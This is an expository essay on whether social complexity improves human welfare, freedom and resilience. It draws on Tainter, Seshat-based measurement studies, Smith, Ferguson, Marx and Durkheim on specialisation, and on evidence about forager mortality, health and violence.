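# Is a More Complex Society a Good Thing? Welfare, Autonomy and Resilience

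## What makes one society more complex than another, and what would make that good?

For almost all of human history, people lived in small communities that governed themselves and met most of their own needs. Today most people live in states with millions of members, do one job out of thousands, and rely on strangers for food, heating and medicine. Philosophers and social scientists have argued since at least the eighteenth century over whether this change made people better off. Defenders of complex societies point to long lives, wide choice and protection from violence. Critics point to taxes and bosses, work that uses only a small part of a person's abilities, and the danger that such an intricate system will one day break down. The two sides often argue about different things, because "complex" and "better" each have several meanings and the societies being compared change from one argument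 to the next.

### Parts, roles and ranks

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the archaeologist Joseph Tainter (1988) described a society's complexity in terms of its size, the number and distinctness of its parts, the variety of its specialised roles, and the variety of mechanisms that organise these into a working whole. Leaving size aside for now, social complexity is the number and variety of a society's parts and roles, together with the arrangements that coordinate them. The arrangements matter as much as the parts, because a thousand craftsmen, each with a different trade, would starve without markets, customs or officials to bring them grain. The merchants and officials also add roles of their own.

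Foragers, people who live mainly by hunting, gathering and fishing, have no more than a few dozen distinct social roles, while modern European censuses list between 10,000 and 20,000 occupations. Tainter took both figures from the archaeologist Randall McGuire, who also thought that an industrial society may contain more than a million different "social personalities" (roughly, the combinations of roles that individual people fill). Such counts depend heavily on who classifies the jobs. Wolpert and Harper (2024), in *The computational power of a human society*, propose the number of occupations as a measure of complexity. They note that the United Nations classification has 436 occupations at its finest level and the European Union's has 3,008, while the American one used for their own chart has 867. Foraging bands and industrial economies differ greatly under any of these classifications,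 but a ten per cent difference between two industrial economies might disappear under a different one.

Small-scale societies, at the simple end of the range, live mainly from local resources and have few specialised offices. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* (Hamilton, Walker and colleagues, 2020) describes the Hadza of Tanzania, a foraging people of about 1,000 who form mobile bands of around 20 that split and merge over the year. Leaders in the simplest societies can persuade but cannot command. Chiefdoms have permanent offices with real authority, although obligations to kin limit the chief's power. A state's government has a monopoly of force and can tax, conscript and make law across a territory. States are only about 6,000 years old, and Tainter cites an estimate by Robert Carneiro that independent local communities dominated 99.8 per cent of human history.

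Complexity has two dimensions, heterogeneity and hierarchy. Heterogeneity means differences of kind among roles and groups, such as potters and midwives. Hierarchy means differences of rank, power or access to resources, such as those between landlord and tenant. The two do not always increase together, even though specialists need someone to coordinate them. Tainter reports that in early civilisations, inequality tended to start high while heterogeneity was still low. Later, as several separate hierarchies developed alongside one another, heterogeneity rose and inequality fell.

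Hierarchy can mean the number of levels in a chain of command or the amount of power at the top of it. In *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026) tested whether these go together. They scored 40 cases from 31 past polities (independent political units) for how autocratic they were, using clues such as whether leaders made decisions in a palace or a council house and whether monuments glorified a ruler. Population accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in their index, and the number of levels in the civic and ceremonial hierarchy for about 17 per cent. Within precolonial Mesoamerica alone, scores ranged from highly democratic to highly autocratic. The sample is small and reflects the team's expertise, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a large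 society with many levels must concentrate power in a few hands.

Population, wealth and technology usually grow along with complexity, so it is easy to mistake an argument about one of them for an argument about another. Population is the easiest to separate from complexity. Hamilton and colleagues sorted 1,121 traditional societies into five levels by the number of layers of political authority above the local community. With each extra layer, the average population was roughly four times as large and the territory twice as large. Average population ranged from about 5,000 people at the lowest level to 1.6 million at the highest. But population varied enormously within each level. A society one standard deviation above the average for the lowest level, on the logarithmic scale the researchers used, would have more than 100,000 people, about four times the average for the next level up.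 They concluded that complex societies tend to be large and dense, but that large and dense populations are not necessarily complex. This is a good reason to treat size as something that usually accompanies complexity, not as part of it, which is how Tainter treated it.

Technology can outlast a political order. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) observe in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* that Italy had writing, texts and coins before Rome's great expansion and kept them after Rome fell. Wealth can also grow without a society becoming more complex, as when foragers find a richer valley and become better off without adding any new roles. In modern economies, wealth and complexity are much more closely linked. Wolpert and Harper show that average income rises with the number of distinct occupations across American cities, but their chart does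 not establish whether specialisation made the cities rich or whether rich cities could support more specialists.

These distinctions affect how much we can credit to complexity or blame on it. If children survive because of vaccines, we can credit complexity only to the extent that vaccines depend on it. Inventing and making vaccines requires laboratories, factories and many kinds of specialists, but the village where a nurse gives the injection may be simple in most other respects.

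### Putting a number on it

Much of the recent work measuring social complexity uses Seshat, a databank in which research assistants, guided by historians and archaeologists, code what scholars know about past polities. Turchin and colleagues used it to study 414 societies in 30 places, three in each of ten world regions, following each place century by century from the beginnings of farming to 1900 at the latest. They grouped 51 variables into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, professional officials and courts, infrastructure, writing and record-keeping, kinds of texts produced, and money.

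They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the nine scores that varies most across the cases, then the next such combination that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The team had expected to need two combinations, one for scale and another for specialisation and its products, but one was enough. It captured 77 per cent of the variation, and all nine characteristics contributed to it about equally. The researchers also held back one world region at a time and predicted each characteristic of its polities from the others, using formulas fitted to the rest of the world. The predictions were very good for North America, good for Africa and East Asia, and bad for Southeast Asia, where they had only eight polities to predict.

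So it is roughly meaningful to say that Song China was more complex than a Mississippian chiefdom. It is less clear how much the single scale depends on the choice of characteristics. In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) note that anybody would expect the nine characteristics to increase together. They also object that data can have a great deal of further structure even when the first component dominates. If points lie along a long wave, for example, the first component may account for 98 per cent of the variance without capturing the wave, which is the interesting thing about them.

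Shin and colleagues examined the second component of the same data, which they count as 285 distinct polities observed at 414 points. This component explains only 6 per cent of the variation and contrasts scale with the handling of information. As overall complexity grew, it fell, rose and fell again. On their reading, polities at first grow mainly in people and territory. Beyond a "scale threshold", which Upper Egypt had reached by about 3600 BC, development is mainly in writing, money and texts. Beyond an "information threshold", where they place Susiana in south-western Iran around 3000 BC, growth is again mainly in scale. They suggest that a polity without good records stops growing, or grows and then falters.

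The researchers identified the thresholds by reading plotted curves, and they call them porous. The pattern is also much weaker in the Americas, where only Cuzco under the Inca crossed the second threshold. The sample did not include the Maya, Teotihuacan or the Aztecs. If the finding holds, societies become more complex by gaining more subjects at one stage and more clerks and coins at another, and there is no reason to expect both changes to affect people's lives in the same way.

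*The two types of society* (Miranda and Freeman, 2020) found that 271 societies clustered into two broad groups, which could also be divided into five. The analysis ran a clustering algorithm on a cleaned version of the Seshat data, with the gaps filled by a different method. Societies in the more complex group had a written script, which most in the simpler group lacked. Societies in the middle cluster stayed there for only 200 to 500 years, which suggests that it was a transitional stage. Some societies in different groups had nearly the same overall score, so a single number misses real differences in how societies are organized.

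Shin and colleagues also saw two clumps in the databank, but argued that they are probably an artefact. Researchers began measuring different regions at different dates and stages of development, which can produce a pile of cases at the low end of the scale. Miranda and Freeman checked their clusters against tables of random numbers, which makes pure noise unlikely but doesn't address the objection about starting points. Peter Peregrine had earlier found a similar pair of groups in a different dataset, which supports their result. Until somebody rules out the artefact, a continuous scale is the safer assumption. It also discourages the idea that people face a choice between two kinds of society.

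Missing evidence is a more general worry. About 3,700 of the roughly 21,000 entries in the 2018 analysis were blank. Turchin and colleagues filled them with many alternative sets of plausible values and found that their result held up. A later Seshat study, whose authors included several of the databank's architects, had the same problem. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, recount how this study, published in *Nature* in 2019, reported that complex societies came before belief in moralising gods. Critics then showed that most of the relevant entries were missing and that the team had recoded them as evidence of absence. The result reversed when only observed data were used, and the article was retracted in 2021. The databank has grown since. Seshat now lists 542 polities and 77 variables for social complexity, and the latest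 public release on its *Data* page is Polaris-2026.

The score has some omissions that adding more polities would not fix. Turchin and colleagues concede that it leaves out the marriage rules of the Aranda in Australia and the norms by which Turkana herders assemble large raiding parties, though both are intricate. Wolpert and Harper note that many regions reached the top of the scale hundreds or thousands of years ago, because the databank's designers did not build it for industrial societies. The score can therefore help to rank Rome and Cahokia, but it is of little use for comparing 1900 with today. It also does not measure how well people lived. Turchin and colleagues say that more complex societies "are not necessarily 'better'", and Wolpert and Harper say much the same.

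### Better by which yardstick?

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person, and philosophers have three main accounts of it. Hedonists say it consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering. Desire theorists say a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. A third group says that some goods, such as health, knowledge, friendship and achievement, improve a life even when they bring little pleasure and the person never wanted them.

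The accounts can disagree about the same life. Suppose a farmer's daughter moves to a city and trains as a radiographer. She knows more and has achieved more, so the list theorist sees a gain, but she may or may not enjoy her days more. She will also have learned to want a larger flat, a better post and a holiday abroad, so she may satisfy more desires but a smaller share of them. Complex societies produce desires as well as the means of satisfying them, which makes the desire theory awkward to apply to the change from one kind of society to another.

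Freedom has at least three senses. Negative freedom is the absence of interference by other people. Personal autonomy is directing one's own life by choosing among acceptable options, so a person whom nobody obstructs may still lack it if every option is bad. Collective self-government is a group's power to make the rules it lives under. Tainter's account of the simplest societies shows that a society can have more of one kind of freedom than another. People there have direct access to the resources they live on and can leave when a situation becomes intolerable, which protects them from would-be rulers. But custom obliges them to share and prevents them from accumulating wealth, which is interference by any ordinary standard. Their options are also limited, since someone who would have made a fine surgeon cannot become one.

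Resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and go on meeting people's needs, is a property of societies. It has to be assessed separately because averages don't show it. Two societies may eat equally well in normal years but fare very differently in a drought, and comparing them in a good decade will miss the difference. There is no agreed way to weigh welfare, freedom and resilience against each other, so a society may be better than another by one measure and worse by the next.

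### Three comparisons

Even with a yardstick fixed, people who ask whether complexity is good may be comparing quite different pairs of societies.

One comparison is between foragers and agrarian states. Farming began about 11,000 years ago and the first states appeared some 5,000 years later, so Seshat and most archaeological evidence bear on this change. The question "better for whom?" also matters most obviously in this comparison. A royal scribe and a peasant who owed the king grain and labour lived in the same complex society, so an average would not describe either of their lives accurately.

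Another comparison is between agrarian and industrial societies. Occupations multiplied with industrialization, and energy use rose too. Wolpert and Harper roughly estimate that early humans harvested a small multiple of 2,000 kilocalories of energy per person per day, while people now use between 10,000 and 100,000. They credit the industrial revolution with the escape from a world in which population growth cancelled out the gains. Because wealth, technology and complexity all rose steeply together, it is hard to tell what effect each had.

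The last comparison is between today's society and a slightly more complex one, with one more regulator, layer of management, medical subspecialty or supplier in the chain. The relevant measure is the marginal return, the extra benefit from one more unit, which can be negative even when the total benefit so far is enormous. Tainter's theory of collapse depends on the claim that these returns eventually decline. Asking whether someone would like to live without dentists doesn't answer their complaint about a new layer of paperwork, because the complaint is about the marginal benefit of complexity and the question is about the total. Critics make the reverse mistake when they use evidence that early farmers worked harder than foragers to argue against the modern city, whose inhabitants are neither.

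## What does specialisation give people, and what does it do to them?

Occupations multiply because people specialise, each doing a narrow range of tasks and relying on others for everything else. The Scottish philosopher and economist Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with the classic case for specialisation. Near the end of the book, he gave a grim description of what narrow work did to the people who performed it.

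### Pins, nails and baskets

In "Of the Division of Labor", the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith describes a small pin workshop he had seen. Making a pin took about eighteen operations. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, and others cut it, pointed it and ground the top to take the head. Ten men shared the work, so some did two or three operations each. Although their machinery was poor, they could make more than 48,000 pins a day when they exerted themselves, or 4,800 per man. Smith thought that an untrained man working alone might not make one pin in a day and certainly could not make twenty. By these figures, output per man was at least 240 times higher in the workshop, and perhaps 4,800 times.

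Smith's comparison overstates how much the division of labour raises output. His lone worker has no training and doesn't know how to use the machinery, so the ratio includes the effects of practice and tools as well as of splitting up the job. A fairer comparison would be with a trained pin-maker who did all eighteen operations himself, but Smith gives no figure for this.

Smith attributed the gain to greater skill, time saved and the invention of machines. His evidence on skill comes from nail-making and is better than the pin figures. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make two or three hundred bad ones in a day, and one who sometimes made them could make 800 to 1,000. Boys who had never done any other work could each make more than 2,300. Specialising in nails more than doubled output without confining anyone to a single motion, because each nailer still did the whole job, from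 blowing the bellows and heating the iron to forging the head.

Smith argued that people lose time whenever they change tasks. A country weaver with a small farm has to walk between loom and field, and even inside one workshop a man "saunters a little" before he settles to something new. Smith also argued that specialisation leads to new machines, because people who attend to one simple operation all day will look for an easier way to do it. He told of a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. The boy tied a string from the valve to another part of the machine, which then worked the valve while he played with his friends. Smith credited other inventions to specialist machine-makers, and to "philosophers" whose trade was to observe everything.

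Smith thought exchange would bring this output to the poor, at least in a well-governed society. A day-labourer's woollen coat was the joint work of shepherds, wool-combers, dyers, spinners, weavers, merchants and sailors, and of the miners and smiths who made the shears. He even claimed, without offering evidence, that a frugal European peasant was much better provided for than many African kings.

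Two people can also gain from specialising even if neither gets better at anything. Suppose Anna needs one hour to make a pot and two to make a basket, while Ben needs three hours for either. Each works twelve hours. On their own, Anna makes four pots and four baskets, and Ben makes two of each. If Ben instead makes four baskets and no pots, while Anna makes eight pots and two baskets, together they have two more pots than before and just as many baskets. Ben can then trade two of his baskets for three of Anna's pots. He ends up with three pots and two baskets, and she has five pots and four baskets, so each has one more pot than when they worked alone.

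Anna gains even though she is faster at both jobs. She could make two pots in the time she takes to make a basket, while Ben could make only one in the time he takes. Both therefore benefit if they trade at any rate between one and two pots per basket. Specialisation increases their total output, but bargaining power affects who gets the increase. If Anna can insist on the lowest rate, one pot per basket, she gets both of the extra pots and Ben is no better off than he was alone.

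### What narrow work does to the worker

Smith returned to the subject in *On the Revenue of the Sovereign or Commonwealth*, the fifth book of *The Wealth of Nations*. He held that most people's minds are formed by their ordinary work. Someone who spends a lifetime on a few simple operations never meets a difficulty and so never has to think of a way round one. Smith wrote that he usually ends up "as stupid and ignorant" as anyone can be. He loses the ability to enjoy a rational conversation, to feel generous or tender sentiments, and to judge well even in private life. He cannot judge his country's interests or defend it in war, and his body weakens for any work except his own. Smith thought this would happen to most people in every civilised society unless the government took pains to prevent it.

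He contrasted these workers with hunters, herders and simple farmers, whose varied tasks kept their minds active. In their societies every man was a warrior and to some extent a statesman, able to judge how well his chiefs led. But hardly anyone there acquired the refined understanding that a few people have in a commercial society. Commercial societies had more variety overall than simple ones, but less within each person's life.

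This is hard to reconcile with Book I, where the man who changes his tools every half hour becomes "slothful and lazy" and the man with one operation invents machines. In Book V the varied worker is the inventive one. Smith's remarks about machine-makers and philosophers partly resolve the conflict, since a society can become more inventive while most of its workers become less so. But the boy with the string would then be an exception. Smith had no measurements of anybody's mind for either account, and his warning rests on the premise that work forms the understanding.

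Smith's remedy was schooling, which would leave the work itself unchanged. He wanted the state to set up a small school in every parish, cheap enough for a labourer, and pay part of the master's wage (but not all of it, or he would neglect his job). Children would learn to read, write and keep accounts, with some geometry and mechanics instead of a little Latin. Smith also wanted small prizes for the best pupils, and an examination that everyone had to pass before setting up in a trade in a town or village. He pointed to Scotland, where parish schools had taught almost all the common people to read.

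In *Of the Separation of Arts and Professions*, Adam Ferguson (1767), a professor of moral philosophy at Edinburgh, agreed that separating trades was the source of wealth, but the civic loss troubled him most. He feared nations of tradesmen who knew nothing of human affairs beyond their own trade and served the commonwealth without thinking about its interests. He wrote that manufactures prosper most where the workshop can be considered "as an engine, the parts of which are men". He thought the same of soldiers and government clerks, who follow established forms without understanding the policy they carry out.

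Ferguson also saw that others gain what these people lose. A general practises on a larger scale the cunning a hunter uses to lead a small party, while the soldier learns a few motions of the hand and foot. Workshop masters and statesmen may likewise develop broad minds. Ferguson warned that if demands for equal justice ended by making every class equally servile and mercenary, the result would be "a nation of helots" with no free citizens. The helots were the serfs of Sparta, and he admitted that their labour had freed Spartan citizens from drudgery. His model of the complete citizen therefore came partly from a society that was neither simple nor equal. He also concluded that people with narrow occupations were unfit to govern, which is a much stronger claim than that their work teaches them little about government.

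Smith's and Ferguson's accounts are not independent. The two men were friends, born in the same year. According to AdamSmithWorks' *The Two Adams of the Scottish Enlightenment and Political Economy*, Smith once accused Ferguson of plagiarising the pin example, and Ferguson replied that it came from a French source, probably an article in the *Encyclopédie*. Karl Marx later wrote that Smith's warnings merely repeated those of "his teacher, A. Ferguson", a claim the economic historian Rosenberg calls curious.

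Marx's own account of what workers lose is more systematic. The worker, according to Marx, in *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, loses four things:

- **The product.** It belongs to somebody else, and the more the worker makes, the more powerful its owner becomes.
- **The activity of working.** The worker does it under compulsion and for another person, and feels at home only when not working.
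- **"Species-being", or what is distinctively human.** For Marx this is free, conscious production, including production beyond immediate need. Wage labour turns it into a mere means of staying alive.
- **Other people.** If the product and the work belong to someone else, the worker faces that person as a master, and people come to see one another through their positions at work.

Workers can suffer any of these losses without doing repetitive work. A wage-earner with ten varied duties keeps neither her product nor her working day, while a potter who owns her workshop can keep both even if she makes nothing but bowls. Marx counted the division of labour among his premises, but his main target was an economy in which some people own the means of production and others must work for them. More varied work and better schools might satisfy the Smith of Book V, but they would not satisfy Marx.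 Marx also held that workers become poorer as they produce more, which the long rise of wages in industrial countries contradicts. The four losses don't depend on that prediction, since a well-paid employee can suffer all of them.

### Durkheim on happiness and suicide

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim doubted that specialisation had much to do with happiness. In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), he attacked what he saw as the standard view among economists, that people divide their labour ever further to become happier, since more output gives them more to enjoy.

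Durkheim objected that the pursuit of happiness can't explain the division of labour, because enjoyment has limits. People don't notice a stimulus that is too weak, and as it grows stronger each increase adds less pleasure, until it adds none or begins to hurt. A moderate supply of good things would have been enough to bring people to their limit, he reasoned, so if happiness had been the motive, the division of labour would have stopped long ago. He added that changing a way of life is painful, and that the generations who begin the change don't live to see its benefits. He therefore looked for the cause in society itself, where growing and denser populations brought people who had once lived apart into regular contact.

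The argument about motives has a gap, because the desire for happiness could have driven specialisation even if Durkheim was right that happiness had not risen. Suppose one weaver specialises to earn more, undercuts her neighbours and forces them to specialise too. Each was trying to live better, but they may all end up no happier than before.

Durkheim concluded that happiness does not noticeably increase as labour becomes more divided. He compared happiness to health. A healthy simple organism is as healthy as a healthy complex one, and he thought that people in simple societies were at least as content with their lot as Europeans. He used suicide as a measure of happiness. Most people prefer life to death, which he took as evidence that life is good on average, so he reasoned that if more people kill themselves, average happiness must be falling. He wrote that suicide was rare in simple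 societies and common in the most economically and scientifically active parts of Europe. It was more frequent in cities than in the countryside, and in the liberal professions than in farming. By one calculation he cited, it had tripled between 1821 and 1880. He did not conclude that the division of labour caused the suicides, and thought it more likely that the two had merely risen together.

A good test of Durkheim's claim would need much better data than he had. It would follow districts for decades as their work became more specialised, with officials recording causes of death in the same way throughout. It would compare them with districts where religion, family life and city growth changed just as much but work did not. It would also measure ordinary people's happiness separately, to check that the suicide rate tracks average happiness. The claim would survive if happiness rose no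 more in the specialising districts than in the others.

The separate measure matters because suicide is rare. If the annual rate rises from 5 to 15 per 100,000, the other 99,985 people may be enjoying their lives either more or less than before. Durkheim replied that a cause general enough to raise suicide everywhere must depress everybody to some degree. But a change that made both success and ruin more common could raise average happiness and also increase the number of desperate people.

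His comparisons have other weaknesses. He knew of voluntary deaths in simple societies, such as old people who killed themselves to spare their companions a burden, but he classed them as sacrifices rather than signs of unhappiness. England, the pioneer of factory production, did not fit his map, and he remarked that its suicide rate was poorly known. Places with more clerks and doctors may also record a larger share of their suicides.

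Four years later, Durkheim himself identified the most serious confounders in *Suicide* (1897, abridged in *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology*). He found higher suicide rates in Protestant countries than in Catholic ones, and among unmarried men than married men. Rates fell during political upheavals that united people, and rose during both economic crises and sudden booms. He explained much of this by how closely religion, family and political life bind people together. A city with many trades may also have weak churches and many single lodgers, so its suicide rate cannot isolate the effect of the trades. In a later chapter, *Practical Consequences*, he also asked whether the current level of suicide in modern societies was normal or abnormal, because the answer would determine whether reform was possible.

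### Better work, or less of it

A cabinet-maker or a midwife has one occupation but doesn't repeat one motion all day. Both meet new difficulties every week, which Smith thought the pin-maker lacked. A complex society also has places for unusual talents. An essay from AIER, a free-market research institute in the United States, gives the example of a gifted musician in a simple society, who might never discover the gift and would in any case lack instrument makers, fellow musicians and large audiences. It is an opinion piece, with no figures on how many people find work that suits them. Smith noticed that the complicated jobs of his day went mostly to people "of some rank or fortune", so the benefits of specialisation depend a good deal on how many such jobs there are.

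Jobs that offer variety and autonomy seem to have become more common in recent decades. *Placing job characteristics in context*, a cross-temporal meta-analysis, compares average survey answers from different years. It finds that since 1975 workers have, on average, reported using a wider range of skills and having more freedom to decide how to do their work. Modern economies remained specialised over that period, so specialisation doesn't have to make work steadily narrower. But the data begin two centuries after Smith's pin workshop, so they cannot show what workers lost when factories replaced crafts. The averages could also have risen because the dullest jobs moved to other countries.

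Employers can add variety without abolishing specialised jobs, for instance by rotating people between tasks. Across 56 studies covering about 284,000 people, rotation was associated with higher job satisfaction (a correlation of 0.27), better psychological health (0.20) and slightly less stress and burnout (−0.13). These links are modest, since a correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7 per cent of the variation in satisfaction. Rotation also had a small positive correlation with productivity (0.13), although Smith's argument about sauntering implies a negative one. However, firms that rotate their staff may be better run in other ways, which could explain some of these correlations.

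Workers also change their own jobs, which psychologists call job crafting. *Does job crafting affect employee outcomes via job characteristics?* (2024) combined 58 samples with 20,347 employees. People who built up the resources in their tasks reported better well-being, and in the statistical model, this link ran through the characteristics of their jobs. The analysis was cross-sectional, meaning it compared people at one time, so the link may exist because cheerful people are readier to reshape their work. Sonnentag (2023), in *A review on health and well-being at work*, reports that longitudinal studies, which follow people over time, have challenged the assumption that influence runs mainly from the job to the worker's well-being.

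Edelmann (2026) notes that most research on how workers redesign their jobs looks at individuals. It screened 12,946 studies for evidence on teams that redesign their work together and kept 90. This gap matters for Ferguson's and Marx's criticisms of specialisation, because a worker who rearranges her own tasks gains some variety but may have no more say than before over what the firm makes or who owns it.

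Machines can take over the dullest tasks altogether, as the boy's string did. Whether the worker benefits depends on what happens to the time saved. The boy got to play, but an employer who noticed might have given him a second valve to mind, or dismissed him.

The same is true of using the gains to work less. Anna, who makes pots and baskets, sets her own hours, so she can skip her eighth pot and stop after eleven hours with everything she would have made alone in twelve. A pin-maker who makes 4,800 pins in a twelve-hour day makes twenty in three minutes, but he can't go home then, because his employer sets the hours and he needs bread rather than pins. Smith observed that farming gains much less than manufacturing from the division of labour, because ploughing, sowing and reaping come at different seasons and one person often does them all. Corn was therefore not much cheaper in rich countries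 than in poor ones, however cheap pins became.

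## Do people live longer, safer and easier lives in complex societies?

Narrow work might be worth accepting if complex societies keep people alive, healthy and safe, and leave them some free time. Researchers can compare these conditions more directly than states of mind, because they can count deaths, injuries and hours of work. But the records are uneven. The best figures for foragers come from a few groups that anthropologists studied in the twentieth century, after farmers, ranchers and governments had reached most of these groups.

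### Survival

*Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* (Gurven and Kaplan, 2007) compiles the most reliable death records for small-scale societies with little or no modern medicine. These included five forager groups: the !Kung of southern Africa, the Hadza, the Ache of Paraguay, the Hiwi of Venezuela and the Agta of the Philippines. Life expectancy at birth in these groups ranged from 21 to 37 years, and on average 57 per cent of children reached 15.

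A society can have a life expectancy at birth of 37 even if hardly anyone dies near that age. Suppose 45 per cent of the people born in it die in childhood, at an average age of 3, and the other 55 per cent die at an average age of 65. Life expectancy at birth is then 0.45 × 3 + 0.55 × 65, or about 37.

Forager adults died younger, on average, than the adults in this example. Those who reached 15 lived for another 38 years on average, to about 53. The most common age of adult death was about 72, but most adults died younger. Among the Hadza and the Ache, only about a quarter of adult deaths came at or after that age. If every child in the five groups had reached 15 and later death rates had stayed the same, average life expectancy would have risen from 31 to about 53. The world average was 73.3 in 2023, according to World Health Organization estimates in Global Issues' *Global life expectancy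 bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). Child deaths therefore explain about half of the gap in life expectancy between these foragers and people today, and earlier adult deaths explain the rest.

Gurven and Kaplan described the risk of dying at each age with a formula that adds three separate risks:

h(x) = a₁e^(−b₁x) + a₂ + a₃e^(b₃x)

Here h(x) is the yearly death rate at age x. The term with a₁ is the risk from infancy, which falls as a child grows. The constant a₂ covers risks that are the same at every age, such as some accidents, and the term with a₃ is the risk from ageing, which grows exponentially. In a typical small-scale society, the total risk was about 1 per cent a year at age 10 and 2 per cent at 40. It doubled again before 60 and again by 70. The groups differed mainly in how many young children died.

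Sweden in the 1750s had a king, courts, an army and a clergy that registered births and deaths, yet its people lived only about as long as foragers. Life expectancy at birth was 34, 60 per cent of children reached 15, and the most common age of adult death was 72. Sweden was not unusually unhealthy for an agrarian state. *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation* (Volk and Atkinson, 2013) collects death rates for 20 forager and 43 historical populations, and estimates that about 27 per cent of infants died in their first year and 47.5 per cent of children died before adulthood. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) uses this work to compare the two kinds of society. Among foragers, 49 per cent of children died before adulthood, as did about half of children in historical societies as far apart as ancient Rome and imperial China.

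These estimates are probably too low, because parish registers often left out babies who died soon after birth and small bones decay quickly. Birth rates provide a check. If couples have four children on average and the population stays the same size, about half of those children must die before having children of their own. Couples in the past usually had more than four, and the world's population barely grew.

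Child deaths have since fallen to about 4 per cent worldwide. Much of the fall is recent, as one child in four still died in 1950. *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (Sharrow, Hug and colleagues, 2026) estimates that deaths before the age of five fell from 93.5 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 37.4 in 2024. The rate is still 71.6 in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 4.5 in Europe.

Even so, the country with the highest child mortality today has a far lower rate than the historical societies did. In Niger, 15 per cent of newborns die before adulthood, compared with about 45 per cent in eighteenth-century France. *Prehistoric Myths in Modern Political Philosophy* (Widerquist and McCall, 2017) argues that the least advantaged people in states are worse off than they could reasonably expect to be in a stateless society. That may still be true of some people's lives as a whole, because these figures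 measure only child survival, and a national average can hide a slum with a much higher death rate.

Foragers who joined larger societies within living memory fared very differently. About 40 per cent of the Ache died within a decade of contact with outsiders, mostly from new diseases. Among the survivors, death rates for older children and adults then fell to between a quarter and a third of their level in the forest, and life expectancy at birth rose from 37 to 50. The !Kung made a similar gain after they settled near cattle posts and began to receive milk and government rations. Agta who became landless peasants on degraded land did worse, with more malnutrition and infectious disease. Gurven and Kaplan caution that settlement in recent decades has often come with vaccines and sanitation. The first peasants had neither, so their health may well have worsened or at best stayed the same.

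### Health

Evidence on health before written records comes mostly from skeletons. Hunger and illness in childhood can stunt growth and leave grooves in tooth enamel, and some kinds of anaemia leave small pits in the skull. *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), edited by Mark Cohen and George Armelagos, compared skeletons from before and after the adoption of farming in many parts of the world. In most regions, the farmers had more signs of infection and poor nutrition. This is what one would expect if they lived on a few starchy crops, in crowded villages, close to their own waste. Small mobile groups also have too few people to sustain many epidemic diseases.

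Height seems to have followed a similar pattern in Europe. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) measured 167 ancient skeletons and compared each person's height with the height their DNA predicted. Relative to this prediction, people from the Neolithic, when farming began, were nearly 4 centimetres shorter than earlier foragers, though the sample was small and the difference was barely statistically significant. Heights recovered through the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages, while many European societies were becoming more complex, so the loss seems linked to early farming rather than to complexity in general.

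But a cemetery is a biased sample, because it shows the health of people who died at each age, not of those who survived. James Wood and colleagues named this problem the osteological paradox in 1992. Suppose the same infection strikes two villages. In one, hungry children die within days, before the disease can mark their bones. In the other, well-fed children survive with scarred bones and die at 60. An archaeologist who counts scars will find more of them in the healthier village.

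Birth rates cause a similar problem. A village with more births has more young people and so buries more of them, which lowers the average age in its cemetery even if nobody's chance of survival has changed. Farmers generally had more children than foragers, so the younger dead in their cemeteries may partly reflect larger families. Height can also be misleading. If small, sickly children were more likely to die among foragers than among farmers, the foragers who grew up would look healthier than their group was.

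Estimates of age are also unreliable for older skeletons. In some reconstructions of prehistoric populations, only 2 to 9 per cent of people live to 50, and the death rate by age 45 is more than seven times that of recent foragers. Gurven and Kaplan consider this implausible because the two groups were genetically almost the same. When they recalculated one such reconstruction using the pattern of ageing among living foragers, life expectancy at birth rose from 20 years to 28 or 33, depending on which part of the formula they corrected. The skeletons still make it likely that many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them, but they are a poor guide to how large the difference was.

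Foragers were clearly healthier in some ways than people in rich countries today. Obesity was rare, blood pressure and cholesterol were low, and heart attacks seem to have been uncommon. Illnesses, largely infections, caused about 70 per cent of deaths in the small-scale societies in Gurven and Kaplan's sample, and degenerative diseases only 9 per cent. In industrial countries, people survive the infections and live long enough to develop heart disease and cancer, so they spend some of the added years in poor health. The WHO estimates healthy life expectancy, the number of years a person can expect to live in good health, at 62.8 years worldwide. That is about ten years less than total life expectancy, but still about twice the total life expectancy of the five forager groups.

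### Violence

Scholars disagree much more about violence. In *War Before Civilization* (1996), the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley argued that raids and ambushes killed a larger share of people in small-scale societies than war killed in modern states. The economist Samuel Bowles (2009) used archaeological and ethnographic evidence to estimate that war caused about 14 per cent of deaths among foragers. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker gave a similar average for prehistoric sites, but put the figure for the whole world in the twentieth century at about 3 per cent, even counting genocides and man-made famines.

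Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) concluded instead, from records of 21 mobile forager societies, that most lethal violence in mobile bands is homicide and only a small part is war. They found 148 killings. More than half had a single killer, and nearly two-thirds resulted from accidents, family feuds, executions within the group or personal quarrels. The Tiwi of northern Australia accounted for almost half of the killings.

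Fry and Söderberg classified killings by who did them and why, but they did not calculate a person's chance of dying violently, so their findings don't show how safe people were. A society can have no wars and still be dangerous. The anthropologist Richard Lee counted 22 killings among the !Kung over several decades, or about 29 per 100,000 people a year. That is roughly five times the world's homicide rate today, although the !Kung had a reputation as a peaceful people. In a group of 1,000, one killing every three or four years would produce this rate, and neighbours might remember the years between as peaceful.

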